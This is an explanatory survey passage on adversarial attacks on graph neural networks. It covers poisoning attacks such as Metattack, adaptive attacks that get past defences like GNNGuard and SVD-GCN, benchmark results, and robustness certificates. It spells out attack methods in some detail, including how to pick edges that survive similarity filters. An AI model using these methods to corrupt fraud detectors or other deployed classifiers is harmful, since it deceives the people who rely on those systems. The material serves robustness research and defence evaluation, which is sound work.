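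If the attacker adds the same link before training, paper 1's average rises and the cut-off moves to 0.61. The model now misclassifies papers 4 and 5, although paper 4's links and average haven't changed.

After training, the attacker would do better to link papers 3 and 6. This raises paper 3's average to 0.53, so the model classifies it as physics. No single flip after training causes more than one error in this network.

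### Metattack

Nettack avoids the two-level problem by choosing its changes against a surrogate with fixed weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) addresses the problem directly with a method now known as Metattack. It was the first poisoning attack designed to lower a GNN's accuracy over a whole graph.

Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting normally chosen before training, such as the size of each training step. Researchers could already improve hyperparameters by calculating how a small change in one would affect the trained model. Zügner and Günnemann used this calculation to find changes to the graph that would make the trained model worse.

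Training updates the weights in steps:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L( f(A, θₜ) ).

Here α is the step size. Each step uses the adjacency matrix A, so the final weights depend on A through every step. If an entry of A changes slightly, the attacker's objective changes by

dO/dA = ∂O/∂f · ( ∂f/∂A + ∂f/∂θ · dθ/dA ).

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect on the predictions, which an evasion attack also uses. The second is the effect through training, which changes the weights. In the six-paper network, adding the link between papers 1 and 5 directly lowers paper 5's average by 0.17 and, through training, raises the cut-off by 0.11. For paper 4, the direct effect is zero, so the whole change comes from training.

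The attack works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the current graph. In the main experiments, this takes 100 steps.
2. Trace the objective's gradient back through those steps to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
3. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have an edge, because for them a flip means a removal.
4. Make the permitted flip with the highest score, and start again from step 1 until the budget is used up.

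The attacker doesn't know the real model's architecture, weights or outputs, but sees every edge, every node's features and the training labels. Zügner and Günnemann tested two objectives. One is the loss on the training nodes. The other uses the surrogate model's predictions as labels for the remaining nodes, and it did more damage overall. They kept the 2018 study's limit on changes to the degree distribution and didn't allow the attack to leave any node without edges.

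With a budget of 5 per cent of the edges and labels for 10 per cent of the nodes, a GCN trained on the changed graph misclassified these percentages of the unlabelled nodes:

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Random flips that use the true classes | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Gradient without the effect through training | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Metattack | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

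In the third row, leaving out the second term of the gradient made the attack almost useless on the two citation networks. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignores the links.

The random flips added edges between classes and removed edges within them. Most of Metattack's flips on Cora-ML also followed this pattern, and 71 per cent were new edges between papers of different classes. The pattern alone therefore doesn't explain the damage.

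Metattack was weaker when the attacker saw only 30 per cent of the nodes. With a budget of 10 per cent, it raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML to 21.2 per cent. On Citeseer, the error rate rose only from 28.5 to 28.7 per cent, well within the margin of error.

Zügner and Günnemann also swapped weights between models trained on a clean version of Cora-ML and on one with 25 per cent of its edges changed. Weights from the clean graph gave an accuracy of 85 per cent on that graph and 83 per cent on the poisoned one. Weights from the poisoned graph gave 52 per cent even on the clean graph. The attack therefore did most of its harm during training, and the changed edges had little effect on a model that was already trained.

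These edges were chosen to disrupt training, so this result doesn't show that a trained model is safe. In the tests described earlier, PR-BCD, which chooses edges for a fixed model, did far more damage with the same relative budget. But *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* calls poisoning more damaging than attacks after training, and in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a single Nettack flip on Cora succeeded more often before training than after it.

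### Stronger poisoning attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues combined Metattack's gradient with projected gradient descent, which adjusts many partial flips at once instead of committing to one complete flip at a time. The resulting attack, Meta-PGD, was often stronger than Metattack. They also found that taking gradients through training almost always works better than reusing changes from an evasion attack.

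Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, found that Metattack rarely adds or removes edges between two unlabelled nodes. With labels for 10 per cent of Citeseer's nodes, about 81 per cent of all pairs consist of two unlabelled nodes, but on average only 0.5 of Metattack's roughly 182 flips involved such a pair. Three later attacks based on the same gradient had the same bias, while ordinary projected gradient descent made about two thirds of its flips between unlabelled nodes.

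The surrogate causes the bias because it trains only on labelled nodes, so the effect through training is largest for edges that touch a labelled node. The harmful link in the six-paper example also involves a labelled paper. Yoon and colleagues gave the surrogate an extra training objective that uses all the nodes, and report that the resulting attack, Metacon, outperforms earlier attacks.

### Robustness by remembering

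Many researchers have tested evasion on transductive data. They train a model on the complete graph, change some edges, and then have the model classify the same nodes. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues showed that a model can pass this test without being robust in any useful sense.

Their argument uses a deliberately trivial defence. The defender keeps a copy of the training graph, discards any changed graph that someone submits, and runs the model on the copy instead. In the six-paper network, an attacker who links papers 3 and 6 after training achieves nothing, because the model still runs on the original chain.

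No model can do better on this test:

1. The perturbation set includes the unchanged graph, so a model's worst-case error is never lower than its error without an attack.
2. With the stored copy, the two errors are equal, because no change reaches the model.
3. If the model also has the lowest possible error without an attack, then no other model can have a lower worst-case error.

Storing a copy therefore perfectly solves the problem that adversarial training is meant to solve, even though the model has learned nothing about attacks. It is a sensible precaution if the graph never changes. But a system that accepts changes to its graph does so because some of them are genuine, and this defence ignores those too.

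Real defences don't usually store a copy, but they can get a similar benefit from self-training, in which a first model labels all the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on these predicted labels along with the true ones. In a transductive test, the first model labels the test nodes using the clean graph, so the second model can memorise those labels.

Gosch and colleagues re-examined a 2019 defence that combined self-training with adversarial training. On Cora, most of the defence's advantage came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could make a GCN less robust, and adding it to self-training helped only slightly.

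Gosch and colleagues then trained GPRGNN, the GNN that learns how much weight to give nodes at each distance, on graphs attacked with a budget equal to the total number of edges. Its accuracy stayed almost constant however many edges an attacker changed, because it had learned to ignore the edges and match each node's features to the guessed label it had seen in training. All eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs that Gosch and colleagues list had used transductive tests.

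### Adding the test nodes later

The remedy is to remove the test nodes and their edges from the training graph. Gosch and colleagues held back 10 per cent of the nodes in most of their datasets, trained on the rest, then added the missing nodes and attacked. If G⁺ is the graph with the new nodes, the goal is to minimise

the average over possible G⁺ of [ the most errors on new nodes that any G′ in Φ(G⁺) can cause ].

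A stored copy of the training graph cannot solve this problem, because it has no information about the new nodes. If a seventh paper joins the chain, the model has to use the links that come with it, and the attacker may have added some of them.

Even then, a model can memorize the older part of the graph. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) uses the inductive setting for this reason and notes that a defender could easily undo an edge flip between two training nodes. Its attack therefore concentrates on pairs that include at least one node under attack.

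In the inductive test, adversarial training worked well, but only with a suitable model. The table shows accuracy on Citeseer under LR-BCD, an attack that limits the changes at each node and has a total budget of 25 per cent.

| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 |
| GCN with adversarial training | 71.8 | 56.2 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 |
| GPRGNN with adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 |
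| Soft Median, an earlier defence | 72.9 | 61.5 |

Adversarial training added 11 points to the GCN's accuracy under attack and 19 to GPRGNN's. A GCN mixes neighbours' values by a fixed rule, while GPRGNN can learn to rely less on the parts of the neighbourhood that attacks disturb. On Cora-ML, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the same attack from 57.0 to 74.4 per cent and barely changed its accuracy without an attack.

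The gain was smaller on Squirrel, a network in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. There, accuracy under attack rose from 28.4 to 33.8 per cent, while accuracy without an attack fell from 40.0 to 37.8.

These figures come from attacks that use full knowledge of the model, but a stronger attack could still lower them. EvA, which searches for flips with a genetic algorithm instead of gradients, reduced accuracy by an additional 11 per cent or so on average compared with the best previous attack.

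Certificates provide evidence that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. Gosch and colleagues classified many randomly altered copies of the graph and took a majority vote. For the adversarially trained GPRGNN on Citeseer, the vote was correct and certified to withstand any five edge removals for 69.8 per cent of the nodes, compared with 4.8 per cent for the ordinary GCN. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model, and has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples.

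### Matching the timing to the system

A threat model should follow the way the operator trains and updates the system:

- If the operator trains a model once and then uses it on new nodes, the main test should be an evasion attack in the inductive setting.
- If the operator has one fixed graph and trains a model to fill in its missing labels, the attacker has to act before training, so the test should be a poisoning attack.
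- If the operator retrains the model on a growing graph, the test needs both attacks, in the order in which they would happen.

Many fraud detectors could fall into the last group. Suppose a platform retrains its detector every Monday on all the accounts and friendships it has recorded. During the week, the weights stay fixed and the detector scores new accounts as they join. A fake friendship made on Wednesday is an evasion attack until Monday, when it enters the training data and can poison the model.

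A single evasion test on Wednesday would miss delayed damage, because a friendship, like the link between papers 1 and 5, may change no predictions this week but several after retraining. The test would also miss how changes build up. Five flips a week add up to 260 in a year, about as many as the usual 5 per cent budget allows on Cora.

The damage can last if the platform uses the detector's past answers as training labels, because a fake account that escapes detection on Wednesday becomes a training example of a genuine account on Monday. If investigators identify the account before then, retraining could instead teach the detector to recognise the attack, and Wednesday's test would overstate the lasting harm.

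A single poisoning test on Monday covers only accounts that already exist. The attacker cannot know on Monday who will join during the week, but can react to new accounts once they appear, and the test misses those later changes.

A more realistic test would follow the platform's schedule. The tester trains the detector, adds a week of new accounts, lets the attacker make that week's changes and counts the errors. The attacker's edges then stay in the graph for the next round of training, unless the platform would have found and removed them. The attacker's budget needs a rate, such as five flips a week, as well as a total.

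## How much do robustness results depend on the threat model?

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose an attacker uses four flips to change a detector's answer for a fake account, and a certificate proves that two or fewer flips cannot change it. The smallest number of flips that works is then three or four. A better attack could lower the upper bound to three, or a better certificate could raise the lower bound to four.

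The two bounds can only be combined if they refer to the same perturbation set. In the tests by Gosch, Geisler and colleagues described earlier, GPRGNN with adversarial training had an accuracy of 70.1 per cent on Citeseer under attack, and a majority vote over altered copies of the graph had a certified accuracy of 69.8 per cent. The model's true robustness does not necessarily lie between these figures, because the attack could add and remove edges with a total budget of 25 per cent, while the certificate covers five removals per prediction and no additions.

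### Attacks built around the defence

An attack that wastes its flips on edges the defence removes gives a misleading upper bound on robustness. An adaptive attack avoids this because its designer knows the defence. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 GNN defences and found that virtually none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Researchers usually computed harmful flips against an ordinary or simplified GCN and then applied them to the defended model.

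Mujkanovic's team sorted the defences by type and picked seven popular ones before running any experiments. For each, they designed attacks that used full knowledge of the data, the model's weights and the defence. The attacker could flip any edges within the budgets given earlier, such as 5 per cent of all edges for attacks made on the whole graph after training.

Some defences were easy to get around. Jaccard-GCN removes edges between papers that have too few words in common, because earlier attacks tended to link dissimilar papers. The adaptive attack uses only edges that this filter would keep. A first working version of the attack took about half an hour to develop.

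SVD-GCN took about three days to break. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only the strongest patterns of links, because Nettack's flips mostly affected the weaker ones. The attack that broke it estimates how much of each possible new edge would survive the simplification, and favours edges at nodes with many links. On Cora-ML, about 100 flips, equal to 2 per cent of the edges, reduced the model's accuracy to below 24 per cent.

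GNNGuard compares the values of linked nodes in every layer and removes an edge if their cosine similarity is below 0.1. For two papers with 20 words each, the first-layer similarity is the number of shared words divided by 20, so the filter removes a link between papers that share one word (0.05) and keeps one between papers that share three (0.15). An attacker can therefore look for papers on other topics that share at least two words with the target.

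Gradient attacks on GNNGuard have another problem, because the filter gives every rejected edge a weight of zero and the gradient therefore does not show whether a slightly different edge would be useful. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged this step while searching for edge flips, then tested the flips on the complete defence. The strongest attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features and removed more edges than attacks on most other models.

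### What remained of the defences

The seven defences did much worse than the original papers had suggested. Almost half were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. Two, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their developers had reported. GRAND trains on randomly altered features. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median, so that a few extreme neighbours have less effect.

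Adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness by about 40 per cent on average, but this does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points. For whole-graph attacks, the measure is the area

∫ ( c(b) − a ) db,

where c(b) is the model's accuracy at budget b, and a is the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the edges. The integral runs from zero to the budget at which c(b) falls to a. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to discard the graph.

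Suppose a GNN's accuracy starts 20 percentage points above that of a network that ignores edges, and this lead shrinks steadily to zero at an attack budget of 10 per cent. The area between their accuracy curves is half of 20 × 10, or 100. If a stronger attack shrinks the lead steadily to zero at a budget of 6 per cent, the area is 60, which is 40 per cent smaller, although accuracy without an attack is the same in both cases.

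Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the settings of both the defences and the GCN to make them more robust, because several defences did badly with their developers' own settings. They also note that many researchers have spent years developing attacks on GCNs, so the upper bound for the GCN is probably closer to its true robustness than the bounds for the defences are to theirs. Future attacks could therefore make the defences look even worse compared with the GCN.

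Among these graph models, the more accurate ones on the unchanged graph also tended to be more robust, whereas robust image models are usually less accurate on unchanged data.

The main experiments used only two small citation networks, and the defences ranked differently on each. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML. In an extra test on OGB-arXiv, a much larger network, a filter based on cosine similarity gave some protection against an attack designed for a GCN. Against an adaptive attack, the filter did slightly worse than no defence.

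*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* found similar weaknesses in a newer family of models. A graph transformer can let every node draw on every other node, and it learns about the edges from quantities such as the shortest path length between two nodes. Path lengths are whole numbers, so an ordinary gradient cannot be used to measure the effect of partly adding or removing an edge. The paper's adaptive attacks replace such quantities with smooth approximations. These attacks showed that graph transformers can be extremely fragile in many cases, but training on attacked graphs made them considerably more robust.

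### A benchmark with less informed attackers

The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues tests a different attacker, who knows the graph and the training labels but not the model or its defence. It covers six datasets and seven attacks, including the L1D-RND baseline. The study took over 453,000 training runs, more than three quarters of them to choose settings for the models.

Each run attacks 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly: the ten with the most edges, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the most confident predictions, the ten with the least confident, and ten chosen at random. Each target has its own budget of one to five flips.

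The average misclassification rate of undefended models rose from 27.78 per cent with one flip to 52.21 per cent with five on homophilous graphs, and from 33.96 to 46.86 per cent on heterophilous graphs, where linked nodes often have different classes. The first flip did more damage on the heterophilous graphs, but later flips added less.

These averages combine attacks with very different results. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified when an attack flips a single edge after training. FGA flips the edges with the largest gradients, and GOttack chooses edges by the positions of nodes in small patterns of links.

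| Attack | GCN on Cora | GNNGuard on Cora | GCN on Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 24.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 6.8 | 47.7 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 69.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 52.0 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 13.3 |

The six published attacks did similar damage to the GCN on Cora. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, the GCN appeared almost perfectly robust when tested only with Nettack, but PR-BCD made it misclassify more than two thirds of the targets with the same budget. Nettack had the best average rank on the homophilous graphs and the second worst on the heterophilous ones.

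Robustness results also depend on how the tester sets up the model. Ngo and colleagues compared GNNs with carefully chosen settings to GNNs with fixed settings under the same threat model. On some datasets, the success rate of one attack, SGA, differed by about 15 percentage points on average.

### The effect of timing

On the homophilous graphs, one flip by Nettack made undefended models misclassify 27.76 per cent of the targets when it came after training and 32.48 per cent when it came before. This is a rise of 4.72 percentage points, or 17 per cent in relative terms, although the paper describes the 4.72 as a relative increase.

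Poisoning was the greater threat to undefended models, but with a defence, evasion was. Averaged over all five budgets, adding a defence cut the misclassification rate under Nettack from 53.6 to 23.56 per cent when the attack came before training (poisoning), and from 49.1 to 32.2 per cent when it came after (evasion).

The reversal does not hold for every defence and dataset. RUNG, a defence that gives little or no weight to edges between nodes with very different values, was the most robust model on the heterophilous graphs. With one flip, attacks after training made it misclassify about 1.5 per cent of the targets on average, compared with 13 per cent for attacks before training.

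### Degree and the unit of the budget

In the benchmark, the undefended models misclassified only 5 to 28 per cent of well-connected nodes when the graph was homophilous and the attack came before training. On Cora, under the three strongest attacks made after training, the rate was 88 per cent for nodes with one edge, 61 per cent for nodes with five, and 31 per cent for nodes with ten.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how fragile GNNs are because they rarely chose well-connected targets. For instance, on Pubmed with three flips, PR-BCD's success rate against a GCN was about 26 percentage points lower when the tester chose targets by degree instead of at random.

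Nodes with many edges are highly robust partly because a fixed attack budget amounts to only a small share of their edges. When Mujkanovic and colleagues made the budget proportional to each target's degree, this advantage disappeared. If the attacker could add or remove as many edges as the target had, attacks succeeded about as often on nodes with five edges as on nodes with one.

The better budget depends on what limits the attacker. If each new friendship takes a fraudster the same effort, a fixed budget is more realistic, and popular accounts really are harder to attack. If a platform flags an account when its number of friends changes by a large percentage, a relative budget makes more sense.

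### When a simple baseline wins

L1D-RND chooses at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes not linked to the target and connects the target to the one with the most edges. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the one whose features, combined with those of its own neighbours, have the largest total.

This should be a poor way to attack a GCN, because a GCN gives little weight to a neighbour with many edges. On undefended models and homophilous graphs, the baseline ranked last of the seven attacks. On defended models, however, it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Each set of 45 combines three datasets, three defended models and five budgets.

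Ngo and colleagues suggest that the baseline's edges may fall outside the patterns that defences are built to resist. The other attacks choose edges that would most damage an undefended surrogate. Those edges often link dissimilar nodes, and many defences filter out such links. An attack that chooses edges without regard to these patterns may then have fewer of its flips filtered out.

If a baseline with no optimisation does more damage to a model than six published attacks, those attacks are far from the worst case for that model, and their low success rates are weak evidence of its robustness.

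### Two verdicts on GNNGuard

GNNGuard was the best defence in the benchmark on homophilous graphs. Its average misclassification rate was 5.01 per cent when one flip was made after training and 5.92 per cent when it was made before. Mujkanovic and colleagues had found no lasting advantage for GNNGuard over an undefended GCN.

The difference comes mainly from the attacker's knowledge. Most attacks in the benchmark choose flips that would harm an undefended GCN or a linear model, and GNNGuard removes many of the new edges. Ngo and colleagues leave out attacks built to get around a particular defence because they want to represent attackers who don't know which defence they face. Both verdicts can be correct, since a defence may stop every attacker who doesn't know how it works and still fail against one who does.

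The benchmark also includes a version of PR-BCD that attacks the defended model directly. In the reported results, this version did only marginally more or less damage than the one that uses a surrogate. But a strong adaptive attack needs more than access to the model. An ordinary gradient search on GNNGuard may get no useful information about the edges that the filter rejects, a problem the earlier study solved by rearranging the filter. The marginal difference is therefore weak evidence that GNNGuard withstands an attacker who knows how it works.

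The two studies also used different budgets, targets and measures, so their numbers would not match exactly even with the same attacks.

On Chameleon, a heterophilous network of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero under every attack and budget. It deleted every edge, including the genuine ones, so changes to the edges could not affect its predictions.

The misclassification rate of zero also depends on how the benchmark counts errors. It selects only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it ignores errors the model was already making. Suppose GNNGuard without edges classifies 45 per cent of pages correctly, and a GCN classifies 60 per cent correctly before an attack and 50 per cent after it. GNNGuard's misclassification rate would be zero and the GCN's would be at least 17 per cent, but the GCN would still classify more pages correctly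 under attack.

A model like this gets a perfect score on one measure but would score close to zero on the area measure of Mujkanovic and colleagues, because that measure counts only accuracy above that of a network that ignores the edges. A report of robustness should always include the model's accuracy on the unchanged graph.

The results may also depend on the size of the graphs. On OGB-arXiv, only three of the seven attacks and two undefended models could complete the benchmark within 120 hours per task. The benchmark therefore compares defences only on graphs with fewer than 20,000 nodes.

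### Checking every graph

A certificate, unlike an attack, must account for every graph in the perturbation set. On a tiny network, one can do this by testing them all.

Take the five-account network again, where accounts 4 and 5 are fake. The shares of posts that link to an outside site are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. A detector averages each account's value once with those of its friends, and flags the account if the result is above 0.5. Account 4 is friends with accounts 3 and 5, so its average is 0.67 and the detector flags it. With one flip, the attacker can produce ten different graphs:

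| Flip | New average for account 4 |
|---|---|
| Add a friendship with account 1 | 0.53 |
| Add a friendship with account 2 | 0.55 |
| Remove the friendship with account 3 | 0.85 |
| Remove the friendship with account 5 | 0.55 |
| Any of the six flips that don't involve account 4 | 0.67 |

Every average is above 0.5, so this table certifies the prediction for a budget of one flip. With two flips, the attacker can add a friendship with account 1 and remove the one with account 5, which lowers the average to (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.40. The smallest successful attack therefore takes exactly two flips.

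Exhaustive testing is impossible on larger graphs, but this small detector has a shortcut. The average is above 0.5 exactly when subtracting 0.5 from each value leaves a positive sum. For account 4 and its two friends, that sum is 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5. Adding account 1 lowers it by 0.4, adding account 2 lowers it by 0.3, removing account 5 lowers it by 0.4, and removing account 3 raises it by 0.2. One flip can lower the sum no further than 0.1, but two can lower it to −0.3. Sorting these four changes gives the worst case for any budget, because it shows which flips lower the sum most.

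With more layers, the friends' values also depend on the graph, and flips that lower one friend's value may raise another's. An exact certificate then requires a search over possible graphs, though a good search can rule out many of them at once.

### Searching with a test that may not know

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents a tool called Roblight that performs such a search. "Satisfiability" here refers to whether any permitted graph changes the prediction. Earlier tools translated this question into equations and passed them to a powerful general-purpose solver. Roblight instead uses a fast test designed for GNNs, which can return "yes", "no" or "unknown".

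In this threat model, the attacker may change only the pairs of nodes in a set F of "fragile" edges, within a total budget and an optional cap for each node. The node features stay fixed. If F contains only existing edges, the attacker can remove edges but not add any. The main version of the method has no cap for individual nodes. It works on directed graphs and GNNs that combine neighbours' values by taking their sum, average or maximum.

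The search works as follows:

1. Mark every pair in F as undecided.
2. Run the fast test to find out whether any way of deciding those pairs, within the budget, changes the prediction.
3. If the answer is "yes", an attack exists. If it is "no", none exists among these graphs, and the search can skip them all.
4. If the answer is "unknown", pick one undecided pair and split the problem in two. In one half, the pair stays as it was and the budget is unchanged. In the other, the pair flips and the budget falls by one.
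5. Repeat the test on each half. Once no budget or no undecided pairs remain, the answer is always "yes" or "no".

A test of this kind can compute a range for each class's score across the graphs that remain. If the target's range for its present class lies above the ranges for all other classes, none of those graphs changes the prediction, and the answer is "no". If the ranges overlap, another class may actually score as high in one of the graphs, or the overlap may come only from combining worst cases that cannot occur in the same graph. Splitting the problem into parts narrows the ranges.

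The search gives an exact answer if it has enough time. But Lu and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. Each extra pair in F can double the work in the worst case, so 20 pairs may need about a million tests and 40 pairs about a trillion. The fast test can avoid most of this work, and the paper reports significantly better performance than earlier tools. It also describes verification at the time as limited to very small GNNs, with about three layers.

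Restricting the attacker to edges they can control makes the threat model more realistic, and it can also make verification easier because there are fewer graphs to check. If the attacker runs accounts 4 and 5 in the five-account network, F contains only the seven pairs that include at least one of those accounts. That leaves at most 2⁷ = 128 graphs, compared with 1,024 when the attacker can change all ten pairs.

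### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on randomly altered copies of the graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues certified this vote. The method can handle larger graphs because it uses only the model's outputs. Flipping a few edges changes the distribution of the copies only slightly, which limits how much the vote can change.

On a sparse graph, the random changes should have separate rates for adding and deleting edges. The version of Cora with 5,278 edges has 3.66 million pairs of nodes without an edge. If each copy flipped every pair with a probability of 0.6, it would gain about 2.2 million edges and the original graph would be lost. With a probability of 0.001, each copy would lose only about five edges, but the vote would certify a prediction against a single flip only if the winning class won more than 99.95 per cent of the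 votes.

Suppose each existing edge disappears with probability 0.6 and each absent edge appears with probability 0.001. The classifier labels one account "fake" in 95 per cent of the resulting copies of the graph and "genuine" in 5 per cent.

The attacker now removes an edge from the original graph. Before the attack, 60 per cent of the copies lacked this edge, and after it, 99.9 per cent do. Copies without the edge are therefore 0.999 / 0.6 = 1.665 times as common. In the worst case, every vote for "genuine" came from such copies, so the share of these votes grows from 5 to 8.3 per cent. Each further removal multiplies the worst case by 1.665 again:

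| Edges removed | Largest possible vote for "genuine" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 23.1% |
| 4 | 38.4% |
| 5 | 64.0% |

The vote is certain to stay "fake" after any four removals. With five, the bound passes 50 per cent, so the certificate fails, although this doesn't prove that an attack exists.

Additions are harder to certify. A new edge appears in only 0.1 per cent of the copies before the attack but in 40 per cent after it. Almost none of the original votes come from copies with that edge, so the worst case counts all the copies that contain it after the attack as votes for "genuine". With the remaining votes for "genuine", the total is 42.9 per cent, and the certificate holds for one addition. With two additions, 64 per cent of the copies contain at least one of the new edges, and the certificate fails.

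The certificate for this prediction covers four edge removals or one edge addition, so it would be wrong to call the prediction "certified for four flips". A combination of removals and additions needs its own calculation. Most published attacks mainly add edges, so a certificate for removals alone leaves out much of what they do.

Stronger certificates also require more random changes. With the rates above, a copy of Cora keeps only about 2,100 of its original edges and gains about 3,700 random ones. The model has to predict the right class despite this noise, or the vote will be too close to certify anything.

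Because the number of copies is limited, a careful certificate also uses a lower confidence limit on the winning class's probability instead of the observed 95 per cent.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same, which is useful only if the prediction should stay the same. A detector that labels every account as fake would be certified, and so would a model that runs on a stored copy of its training graph. An over-robust prediction, which stays the same even when the correct label changes, can also be certified.

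A robustness guarantee covers only the changes in the perturbation set. Neither Roblight nor the voting example covers changes to node features or the registration of new accounts. Both also assume that the model's weights are fixed, so their guarantees don't cover an attacker who changes the graph before training. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* addresses that case.

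If an operator certifies a smoothed vote but runs the model only once on each graph, perhaps because thousands of runs would be too slow, the guarantee does not cover the answers that users see.

Certificates are also hard to compare with the defences that researchers usually test. Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defences do not have one.

Finally, a certificate for a single node can understate how well a model withstands a whole-graph attack. Suppose a graph has 100 test nodes, and one flip can change the prediction for any of them, but each flip affects only one node. No node can be certified against a single flip, so the certified accuracy is zero. Yet an attacker with a shared budget of ten flips can change only ten of the 100 predictions. To prove this, a certificate has to cover all the nodes together and account for their shared graph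 and budget.
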